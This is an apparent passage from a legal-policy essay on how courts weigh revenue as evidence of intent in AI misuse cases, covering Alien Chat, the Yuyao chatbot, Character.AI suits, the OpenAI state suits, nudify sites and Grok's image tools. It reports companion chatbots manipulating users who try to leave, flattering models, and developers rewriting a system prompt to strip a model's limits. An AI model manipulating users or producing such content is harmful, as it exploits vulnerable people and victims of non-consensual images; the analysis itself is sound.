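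By the time police arrested the developers in April 2024, the app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying. Membership fees totaled more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), according to *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026). Police sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The obscene segments came from 141 of the 150 users.

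The sample doesn't show how much revenue came from misuse. If everyone paid about the same, users who had at least one obscene chat contributed roughly 94% of the fees, or 3.4 million yuan. That is an upper limit, because some of them would have kept paying for ordinary conversation, which made up most of their use.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. It inferred their intent mainly from the system prompt, the written instructions they gave the model. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that the prompt allowed explicit sexual content and freed the model from moral, ethical and legal constraints. The court concluded that the developers had repeatedly revised the prompt to make sexual conversations run more smoothly, and that without these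 revisions the model would not have kept producing obscene material. The developers' review system checked only the characters' background descriptions, not the conversations.

The court also mentioned that the app attracted users by ranking the most popular characters and rewarding their creators. This is weak evidence by itself, because rankings and rewards promote any character that people like. Payments to uploaders were weak evidence in the European case against Cyando too. The rankings and rewards are stronger evidence if the developers knew which characters were at the top and why.

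Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, told the court that his client never intended to make a pornographic app and that the instructions were meant to make the characters livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. According to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, he also argued that foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway, which he said technical experts had confirmed. He said the harm was limited because users steered the conversations and nobody else could see them. He thought a start-up that had not built the underlying model should get a warning or an order to fix the problem before anyone considered prison.

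The point about foreign models is the most serious, because it would weaken the connection between the instructions and the result. Zhou asked for experiments to test whether the same instructions would necessarily produce obscene replies. "Necessarily" seems too strict. If 5% of conversations became obscene without the instructions and 29% with them, the instructions would have caused most of the obscenity. The developers' purpose also depends partly on what they expected the instructions to do. Zhou himself said that the instructions described explicit sexual content as expected. The same line mentioned violence and dark themes, which fits his explanation that the developers wanted more dramatic role-play, but the line is hard to reconcile with the claim that sexual content surprised them.

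The appeal court in Shanghai held a hearing on 14 January 2026, adjourned to obtain expert opinions, and held a second hearing on 21 May. It gave its final judgment on 3 December, as Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports. The judges upheld both sentences but changed the offence from producing obscene materials for profit to producing and disseminating them for profit. Prosecutors had originally charged only dissemination, but the trial court replaced that charge with production because it accepted that private conversations lacked the features of dissemination. The appeal judges evidently took a broader view of what the app did.

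### The Yuyao developers

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, reached a similar result, according to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). A programmer named Zheng came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in July 2024 and decided to make money from a similar service. He and five others launched theirs on a foreign platform in January 2025. Customers bought credit, chose a character to chat with and spent points on pictures.

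The service generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 moving ones. Over 9,000 of the 12,500 still images that investigators sampled were obscene, as were over 5,000 of the moving ones. The six defendants collected only $24,000 (about 170,000 yuan), or $4,000 each before costs. The court convicted them all of producing obscene materials for profit, fined them and sentenced them to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

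The low revenue does little to help the defendants on the question of intent. Zheng set out to sell pornography, so his plan would have failed if the service had not produced it, which meets Duff's test for intent. The defendants argued that customers had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that customers could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had deliberately turned a general-purpose model into a tool for obscene output. Judge Zhu Zhanglin said that "technical neutrality" was no defense.

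Zhu also warned against relying too much on quantity. An AI system can easily produce thousands of pictures, so thresholds designed for printed magazines or video discs exaggerate how serious a case is. She thought courts should distinguish pictures made on request from mass-produced ones, and closed conversations from public distribution.

### Producers, not helpers

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected to the Alien Chat verdict, arguing that the developers only supplied a tool. He told the Beijing News that they had at most helped users generate pornography, and he questioned punishing them for helping when nobody had charged the users.

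If Yan is right about the developers' role, the aiding offence would not have covered them either. That offence requires someone else to have committed a crime, and an adult who has a private sexual conversation with a machine probably has not. The prosecution therefore depended on treating the developers themselves as responsible for the output. The trial court found support for this in China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which hold a service provider responsible as the producer of the generated content. Yan's view fits the supplier of a general model better than it fits the developers of Alien Chat, who wrote the model's instructions and controlled what it did in every conversation.

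The classification also affected the sentence, because four years is more than the aiding offence allows. Under Article 363 of the Criminal Law, producing or disseminating obscene materials for profit carries up to three years in prison in ordinary cases, three to ten years in serious cases, and up to life in the most serious.

Under Article 11, courts may treat an unusual price as evidence that a helper knew about somebody else's crime. Article 363 instead makes a purpose of profit an element of the crime, and the Alien Chat developers met that element by charging membership fees. An app that sold only innocent conversation would also meet it, so the fees could not show that the developers wanted obscene output. The courts relied on the written instructions to establish that intent.

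The amount of money seems to have had a modest effect on sentences. The Xuhui court noted that the proceeds, the number of members and the quantity of obscene material were all far above the threshold for a crime. Yet Alien Chat took in about 21 times as much as the Yuyao service, and its principal developer's sentence was only two months longer than the heaviest one in Yuyao. The cases differed in too many other ways to tell how much each court would have added for a larger income.

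The profit requirement matters most for a developer who charges nothing. If the Alien Chat developers had given the app away and earned nothing from it, prosecutors could not have used Article 363. They would have needed Article 364, which punishes disseminating obscene materials without a purpose of profit, requires serious circumstances and carries at most two years in prison. Article 364 doesn't punish production alone, of the kind the trial court found, so the case would have depended on whether a private conversation with a machine counts as dissemination.

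## AI companion services and revenue from risky engagement

The Shanghai courts punished Alien Chat's developers for what the app's characters wrote. In American lawsuits over companion services, which offer conversation with an AI friend, partner or fictional character, plaintiffs often allege that a company kept vulnerable people talking because it gained when they stayed. That conduct is harder to define. Newspapers and language schools also gain when customers stay, so showing that a company benefits from loyal customers is not enough to support the allegation.

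### How conversation becomes income

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) point out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that all three reward a company for keeping users engaged, though in different ways.

Character.AI, one of the most popular services, was free to use and offered a $9.99 monthly subscription. Subscribers got characters with better memories and could skip the queue when the site was busy, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026). Because the fee was flat, long conversations increased the company's income only if they persuaded people to subscribe or stopped them from cancelling.

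A small drop in cancellations can add a lot of revenue. If the same share of subscribers cancels every month, the average subscription lasts one month divided by that share. Suppose an app charges $10 a month and loses 8% of its subscribers each month. The average customer stays 12.5 months and pays $125. If the app cuts the loss to 7%, the average customer stays 14.3 months and pays $143. On 100,000 new subscribers, that brings in about $1.8 million more, before the cost of the extra computing.

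Advertising ties income more directly to the time users spend on an app. An app that sells messages or pictures one by one earns money from each use, as the image service does with its 30-cent credits.

A young company can also profit from growth before it makes any money from its users. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, raised $193 million in 2023. In August 2024 it announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its model and rehired its two founders. To earn that much from $9.99 monthly subscriptions, the company would have needed about 22.5 million people to subscribe for a year. But Google was paying for a model and the engineers who built it, so it is unclear how much the size of the audience added to the price.

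Kentucky cites press reports that the app has more than 20 million monthly users, who chat for more than 2 billion minutes a month. That averages about 100 minutes per user, or just over three minutes a day. The people at the centre of the lawsuits used the app far more than that, so average use is a poor guide to what the company earned from them.

### What the apps say to people who are leaving

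Some people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a friend. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer collections. The share could exceed half among the longest conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, which gives the app a chance to intervene.

The researchers tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the user's side and sent a farewell after four exchanges, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, a wellness app.

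The reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The paper's abstract describes the messages as "real farewells", although no human users were ending a chat. The test measures how the apps behaved after a short, pleasant chat, and real users may get such replies more or less often.

Next, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion the researchers had built, then said goodbye. It answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. The participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

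| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hint of something worth staying for | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
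| Pleading that the companion needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

(In the remaining 3% of manipulative replies, the app carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The researchers did not test that tactic.)

The hint was the most effective. People who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent another 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a neutral farewell. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

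Participants stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave.

The extra time is worth very little by itself. If an app showed an advertisement every five minutes and earned half a cent each time, the 82 or so extra seconds people stayed after the hint would earn about a seventh of a cent, or $1,400 for every million goodbyes. A service funded by flat subscriptions would earn nothing from the extra time unless it also made people less likely to cancel, and the small difference in intention to quit after the hint could easily be chance.

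### Whether the replies show intent

A company that chose replies to maximise income would favour the hint, which held people longest and did not significantly increase their wish to quit. But the hint made up only 16% of the manipulative replies, or about 6% of all replies from the five apps that used such tactics. Pleading and pretending to hold the user back made up about a third of the manipulative replies. Both made people far more likely to say they would quit, so a business that depends on renewals would have reason to avoid them.

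The pattern is easier to explain if nobody chose the replies one by one. A language model playing a jealous lover may say goodbye the way a jealous lover would. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.AI advertises millions of user-created characters, so some of the clingy replies may have come from users' descriptions of their characters. A company could also have trained its model to produce longer conversations without checking how the model prolonged them. The company would then have had a financial motive for the training but might not have known about the tactics.

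This argument is limited because people who rate one message from an imaginary app may react differently from someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. A lonely user might find the pleading flattering and renew their subscription.

The apps' revenue models provide little evidence about whether money was responsible for the manipulative replies. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but two of them had the highest rates of manipulative replies and the third had the lowest rate above zero. Flourish was the only app without paid extras and the only one with no manipulative replies, which fits the idea that money was responsible. But it was also built for mental health and is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit, and one app is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

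De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes arise and whether the designers know how common they are. The best evidence of purpose would be an internal test in which a company compared several replies and chose a manipulative one because it produced more renewals. The paper may become evidence of knowledge. A company whose managers read that 59% of its replies to goodbyes were manipulative, and changed nothing, is in a similar position to the morphine wholesaler after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it.

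### When the user is the injured person

Secondary liability requires that someone else did wrong. A teenager who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning hasn't wronged anyone, so there is no misuse for the company to be complicit in or earn revenue from, even with clear proof that it wanted people to stay too long. The victim or the victim's family usually has to argue that the company itself did wrong.

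The usual claims do not require proof that the company wanted anyone to come to harm, so revenue evidence has different work to do.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | What revenue evidence can add |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company created a foreseeable risk and took too little care | Usage reports that revealed the risk to managers; the means to pay for a precaution |
| Defective design | A flaw in the product, such as a missing age check, caused the injury | A reason why the company left the flaw in place |
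| Deceptive trade practices | The company misled consumers and, in a private suit, caused a loss | What it gained by misleading them |
| Unjust enrichment | The company kept a benefit that it would be unfair to keep | The benefit itself |

Revenue evidence is least useful for proving causation, which is often the hardest part of these cases. A chart showing that income rises with hours of use cannot establish that those hours caused a particular person's depression, because the depression may have led that person to use the app more.

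A company's financial motive can greatly affect the size of an award. In Florida, punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim, normally may not exceed $500,000 or three times the compensation, whichever is greater. The limit rises to $2 million or four times the compensation if the defendant acted solely for "unreasonable financial gain" and its decision-makers knew that the conduct was dangerous and likely to injure someone. A companion company could argue that it did not act solely for financial gain because it also wanted to entertain people or relieve their loneliness.

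### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, became withdrawn, and upgraded to the paid version. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after last messaging one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

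In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took Garcia's allegations as true and let most of the claims proceed. The companies argued that product liability law did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Conway held that it was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, rather than the ideas in the conversations. She was also "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the First Amendment protected the characters' words as speech.

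The claim against Google for aiding and abetting comes closest to complicity because it involves a separate wrongdoer. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies distributed a defective product and that Google knowingly helped. To be liable under the Florida rule that Conway applied, Google had to have actual knowledge of the wrong and give substantial assistance, but it did not have to want anyone to be injured.

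Conway inferred Google's knowledge from its research. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model, before founding Character Technologies. Google declined to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies, and Google employees had warned that people might read too much into such a model's words. Garcia alleged that Character.AI was built on LaMDA. Conway based her finding on assistance on the computing services that Google supplied. She distinguished *Taamneh*, in which the platforms treated ISIS like any other user, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs and the app could not have existed without them.

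*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, identifies a weakness in the inference that Google had the knowledge the claim requires. The warnings concerned an earlier model, and Google had not yet had a chance to present evidence of what either company did afterwards to fix the problem. If Google believed the problem had been solved, it did not have that knowledge.

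Google's financial interest played no part in the ruling on aiding and abetting, although Garcia had some evidence of one. Google took a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, in exchange for its cloud services. A supplier paid this way gains if the customer's business grows, so it has more than the ordinary interest in making a sale. The *Lauria* court might have called this a stake in the venture. But Google's stake was in the company's success, and the company could have succeeded without harming any child.

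Money was directly relevant only to the unjust enrichment claim. Character Technologies argued that Sewell had received the premium features he paid for. Conway let the claim continue because the alleged benefit also included his personal data, which the company allegedly used to hold his attention and collect more data for its models. She was not ready to say that access to the app was a fair exchange for that data. In the claim against Google, improved models were too indirect a benefit, but access to Sewell's own data could be enough if Garcia proved Google had it.

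Even if Sewell had subscribed from his first day, he would have paid about $110 in fees. A family that could recover only those fees would therefore receive almost nothing, whereas compensation for negligence depends on what the family lost.

Garcia also alleged that the characters deceived users by insisting they were real people. Because this claim resembled fraud, stricter rules required her to state what the defendants obtained through the deception. That includes both the company's income and the time and trust of users who never pay.

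In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether Google knew of a defect, whether the design caused Sewell's death or what his data was worth.

### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders the same month, mainly under consumer protection law. The state alleges that they "deliberately prioritized blitzscaling, product development, and future profits" over children's safety. (Blitzscaling means growing as fast as possible at the expense of efficiency.) It also alleges they collected millions of dollars in revenue while failing to protect vulnerable users.

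Many of the financial details in Kentucky's complaint, including the subscriptions and the company's use of customer data, appear in the part that explains why a Kentucky court may hear the case. Selling subscriptions to Kentuckians shows that the company does business in the state, but it doesn't show whether the company meant to harm them.

A more useful allegation is that the company tracked its users by age group, including those who said they were under 13. If managers received those figures, they knew that children were using the service and could see how much they used it. The figures would then be evidence of knowledge, like the image service's sales reports.

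Kentucky also quotes Shazeer, who said in 2023 that large companies worry about products that can say anything, and compared their risk with their potential gain. He wanted to "launch as fast as we can". The remarks suggest that he knew of some risk and thought a start-up was better placed to take it, but they do not show that he had harm to children in mind. Many founders talk this way about products that never injure anyone, so the remarks are only modest evidence without the warnings he had allegedly heard at Google.

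Kentucky also alleges that the company created characters in response to demand and market trends, and that the service offered characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. If the company made or promoted characters meant for small children, that would be stronger evidence than its total income that it sought young users. But users created some of the service's characters, so the strength of this evidence depends on who made the children's characters and what the company did with them.

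According to Mondaq, Kentucky alleges that the company used data it had already collected from users to improve its language model, and concealed material facts about its collection of children's data. On this theory, children's conversations were valuable to the company even if the children never paid.

### The suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). ChatGPT is a general assistant, not a companion app, but the states allege that it behaves like one. They also allege that OpenAI made it agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks.

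*8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's imitation of compassion allegedly encouraged people to spend more time with it. The states link this to profit, accusing OpenAI of pursuing it recklessly (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026).

That link depends on three claims: a more agreeable chatbot keeps people talking for longer, longer conversations increase income, and somebody at OpenAI made or kept the chatbot agreeable for that reason. The first claim is plausible. The second is less certain for subscribers who pay a flat fee. The third is open to doubt because an engineer trying to produce a helpful model could produce a flattering one by accident. Research cited by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that models trained on people's ratings of their answers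 can learn to flatter.

The states may not need the third step, because their claims are about consumer protection. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe when it was not, the statement may be deceptive regardless of why OpenAI designed ChatGPT as it did. Income would then help explain why OpenAI made the statement, as in Rhode Island's case against Meta over scam advertisements.

The allegation about violent attacks is different because it involves a separate wrongdoer. If a user plans a shooting with ChatGPT's help, the user commits the crime, and the traditional question is whether OpenAI is complicit for helping. OpenAI's revenue would be almost no evidence of that, because one attacker's subscription is a trivial sum and the company would have collected the same fee if he had used ChatGPT only for harmless purposes.

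OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack, but acknowledged that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and reminders to take a break, and it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The reminders are some evidence that OpenAI doesn't plan to maximise the time people spend on ChatGPT, since a company with that plan would have little reason to interrupt its users. The strength of this evidence depends on whether people take the breaks, because a reminder that everyone dismisses doesn't reduce OpenAI's revenue.

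The eight states suing OpenAI had recently succeeded with a similar approach to social media. Their suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A settlement of that size will encourage other suits, but it does not establish that income from engagement proves intent.

### Whether giving up income helps the provider

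Companion companies can answer these allegations by arguing that people return because the service does them good. This has some support, since an earlier study by De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduce loneliness. High retention is therefore weak evidence of harm, because a service that helps its users might have the same renewal rate as one that traps them. The study of goodbyes is more useful for distinguishing the two because it measured whether people stayed after saying they wanted to leave.

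Character.AI also announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 the following month. Such a sacrifice can be evidence against intent, but three things weaken that evidence here.

First, the company acted a year after Garcia sued. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% probability that the company wanted children to use the app heavily. If, without legal pressure, 2% of companies that wanted this and 20% of companies that didn't would remove children, the removal lowers that probability to 9%. If lawsuits raise those shares to perhaps 20% and 50%, the probability falls only to 29%.

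Second, the cost is hard to measure. Children who used the free version paid no subscription fees and used expensive computing, so losing them may have saved the company money in the short run. The company would mainly have given up future subscribers and the growth that attracts investors.

The third difficulty is that the restriction was partial. Kentucky alleges that children can avoid it by entering a false birth date, and that a feature called Stories still lets them set up romantic or violent scenes. The attorneys general of 40 jurisdictions have since objected that the limits are voluntary and incomplete, and that a future owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The risk of reversal is a good reason to want a binding order, but it isn't evidence of what the present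 managers intended.

A restriction introduced in late 2025 is also poor evidence of what the company wanted in 2023, when Sewell Setzer began using the app. The federal rules of evidence likewise bar a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove that the company had been negligent or that its earlier design was defective. Otherwise companies might put off improvements for fear of losing lawsuits.

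Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, hoping to sell the business. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it cited high costs and possible liabilities from litigation, but did not say that losing its younger users had ruined it. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company had made its product worse and was still burning through cash.

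These losses make the millions in revenue weaker evidence that the company put profit before safety, because it may have been spending more on its heaviest users than it earned from them. They do not refute the claim, however. Kentucky accuses the company of pursuing future profits, and a company that is running out of money has a stronger reason to keep every user it can.

### Rules on engagement design

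Legislatures can regulate how an AI companion behaves without asking why the company built it that way. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion services to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Services must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind the user to take a break at least every three hours.

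Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A single $1,000 award equals more than eight years of revenue from one $9.99 monthly subscription. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove the company's revenue or motive.

An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use or giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The rule against encouraging use would have covered the chatbots' replies to goodbyes in De Freitas's study, but it might also have covered a companion asking a lonely user how her day had been.

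China's internet regulator addressed engagement more directly in the draft of its 2026 rules for human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft barred companies from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and would have let parents block their children's purchases. It also required companion services to provide an easy way to exit and not to obstruct users who want to leave.

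The ban on certain design goals again requires proof of purpose, which is hard to establish because a company can describe almost any feature as an attempt to be friendly. The time limits avoid that problem but miss much of what the researchers found. Their participants had talked for 15 minutes at most before saying goodbye, and even the most effective reply kept them for less than two more minutes on average, so no reminder would have appeared. The rule about leaving fits the evidence better. It plainly covers a character that pretends to grab the user's arm. It is less clear whether "one more thing" obstructs anyone, although that reply kept people longest.

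## AI image services and revenue from sexual images of real people

A companion app can harm the person who pays for it, but a service that makes sexual images of real people harms someone other than the customer. It therefore makes sense again to ask how much of the provider's income comes from misuse. That share is much larger for a site that only undresses people in photos than for a general AI model that also does ordinary tasks, such as writing cover letters.

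### Services that sell little else

The 20 undressing, or "nudify", sites whose prices Gibson and colleagues examined are a small part of the market. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that 85 such sites had drawn an average of 18.5 million visitors a month over the previous six months.

Indicator also estimated that 18 of the sites earned between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in the six months. It based the estimate on their subscription prices, the share of visitors likely to buy, and the traffic the sites sent to payment companies. Doubling that range gives about $5 million to $37 million a year. News reports quoted a figure near the top, up to $36 million.

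The sevenfold gap matters for setting a penalty but hardly matters for proving purpose. At either figure, nearly all the money comes from people who want to see someone undressed, and the business would fail without them. An operator can answer that its terms require consent and that some customers upload pictures of themselves. Some surely do, but few people will pay for fake nude images of themselves when they can already see their own bodies.

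In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which together had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He sued under California's unfair competition law, which lets government lawyers sue a business for breaking other laws, including those on fake pornography and child abuse images. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000.

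In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI nudify apps, to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its advertising checks. Alexios Mantzarlis, one of Indicator's founders, had already counted more than 8,000 CrushAI advertisements on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of that year, and found that about 90% of the apps' web traffic came from Facebook and Instagram. Meta had therefore earned money from a nudify service, and supplied most of its customers, before it sued. Meta sold these advertisements through an automated auction, as it did the scam advertisements, so the sales are weak evidence that anyone at Meta wanted them.

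### Grok's "spicy" setting

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a general-purpose product that people use to answer questions, write text and make pictures. xAI has since become part of SpaceX and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

Most of the victims' account comes from two proposed class actions in California. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Berger Montague filed in January for a South Carolina woman, states that xAI launched Grok in 2023 as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other systems rejected. In August 2025 xAI added Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that could produce nudity. The company allegedly advertised this setting as a benefit of its SuperGrok subscriptions, which cost $30 or $300 a month.

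Musk defended the setting that month by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax videotapes. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in March for three teenagers in Tennessee, treats this as a reference to the wider choice of pornography on VHS, and therefore as a business reason for the setting. If that reading is right, the remark is good evidence that Musk wanted income from sexual content, but much weaker evidence that he wanted sexual images of people who had not consented, since VHS pornography did not depend on such images.

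On 24 December 2025, xAI let every user of X, Musk's social network, edit pictures with Grok for free. Anyone could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. According to Lieff Cabraser, requests to put women in bikinis rose sharply after Musk asked on 31 December for a picture of himself in one.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample covering a slightly longer period that about three million images, or 65%, were sexualised images of men, women or children, and that 23,000 appeared to show children.

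Both estimates may include images that were not misuse, because some people may have asked for pictures of themselves or of someone who doesn't exist. But even if only a tenth of the Times's 1.8 million images showed people who had not agreed, Grok was still posting 20,000 of them a day.

At first, sexual images of real people made with Grok brought xAI little direct income, since most X users could make them for free. On 8 January 2026, the company limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. People who asked Grok to undress someone then received a message that read in part "You can subscribe to unlock these features", with a link to a payment page.

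A week later xAI said it would also block images of real people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Berger Montague alleges that this reduced such images in Britain but not in the United States. In early February Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised pictures, even when the user warned that the subject had not consented.

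### Two readings of the paywall

The plaintiffs say that xAI was selling the misuse. Berger Montague alleges that the company "monetized" the images by charging for a service it had previously offered for free, and that the two weeks of free access served as a trial offer. Lieff Cabraser writes that the restriction "merely ensures that xAI will profit from all such content."

X gave a different explanation in mid-January, saying the limit would help it hold people who abused the tool to account. A payment card can usually be traced to a named person, and users who know this may be less likely to abuse the tool. A price also deters casual users, which is how Meta defended its surcharge on suspected scammers.

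The plaintiffs' figures give the second reading some support. Berger Montague says requests did not slow down, and cites researchers who estimated that Grok was producing 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour on 9 January. The Times's estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour during the free period. The researchers may have counted differently, but if the two figures are roughly comparable, the paywall cut hourly output by about four fifths.

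Why subscribers could still get images that free users could not is harder to explain. xAI says its rules forbid sexual images of people without their consent. If it had wanted only to identify abusers, it could have taken their names and refused their requests. By letting paid requests through, xAI accepted that there would be more victims. This suggests that xAI tolerated the misuse, but does not prove that xAI wanted it, because the paywall applied equally to harmless requests.

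The paywall also left out the separate Grok app, where users could still make images for free. A company that wanted to make money from the misuse, or to get its users' names, would have had reason to charge there too. xAI restricted the channel where everyone could see the results, which suggests a third motive, to quieten the public outcry.

Internal messages from the first week of January would do most to settle the question. Strong evidence for the plaintiffs would include a forecast of new subscriptions from people who had been using the service to undress women in images. A staffed plan to match abusive requests to billing records would strongly support xAI.

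Subscription records would also help. Suppose 50,000 more people than usual subscribed in the fortnight after 8 January, and most of them began by asking for sexual images of real people. They would bring in $400,000 a month if they bought X's Premium plan at $8 a month, or $2 million a month if they bought Premium+ at $40. The two complaints differ on which plans unlocked the images. Berger Montague names Premium, while Lieff Cabraser names Premium+ and SuperGrok.

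These subscriptions are flat fees, so the plaintiffs, like Harlan Ellison in his case against AOL, need to show that the images attracted or kept subscribers. The January limits may have produced that evidence. If British subscribers cancelled faster than American ones after xAI blocked the images in Britain, the difference would be a rough measure of how much income depended on the images. It would probably overstate the amount, since the block also stopped some lawful pictures.

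xAI has published some figures about enforcement. It says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts over child-exploitation images and made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for such cases, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). American law already requires providers to report child abuse images they know about, so the reports are weaker evidence of the company's wishes than the suspensions. To support xAI's account of the paywall, the figures would need to show how many abusers it had traced through their payments. They also leave out adult victims.

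### What each suit says about income

The January class action now has four plaintiffs. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas, the venue X's terms specify for users' lawsuits. He refused both requests in late September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

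The plaintiffs in that case allege that the ability to make deepfakes "drives demand" for subscriptions. Their main evidence is that subscribers can make more images a day than other users. But subscribers get more of nearly everything, so this is weak evidence of what they are paying for. The advertising of the spicy setting as a paid benefit is stronger evidence, but it is equally consistent with demand for lawful pornography.

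In the March case, the income reaches xAI less directly. The teenagers allege that an acquaintance of one of them used an outside app to turn school and family photographs into sexual images, and that the app ran on Grok under licence from xAI. They say the company was trying to "outsource the liability" for its tool. They also allege that xAI's own servers generated each picture that an outside app sold. If so, xAI could not easily argue, as a gun maker can, that it loses sight of its product after selling it to a distributor.

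In several claims, the plaintiffs accuse xAI itself of producing, distributing and possessing child abuse images, so those claims do not depend on its income. Another claim uses the same trafficking statute as the suit against Salesforce. Licence fees and subscriptions would probably satisfy that statute's benefit requirement, but it is harder to say whether making a fake image of a girl who took part in nothing is sex trafficking at all. Lieff Cabraser has since added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, whose freely downloadable models were allegedly used to build other nudify apps.

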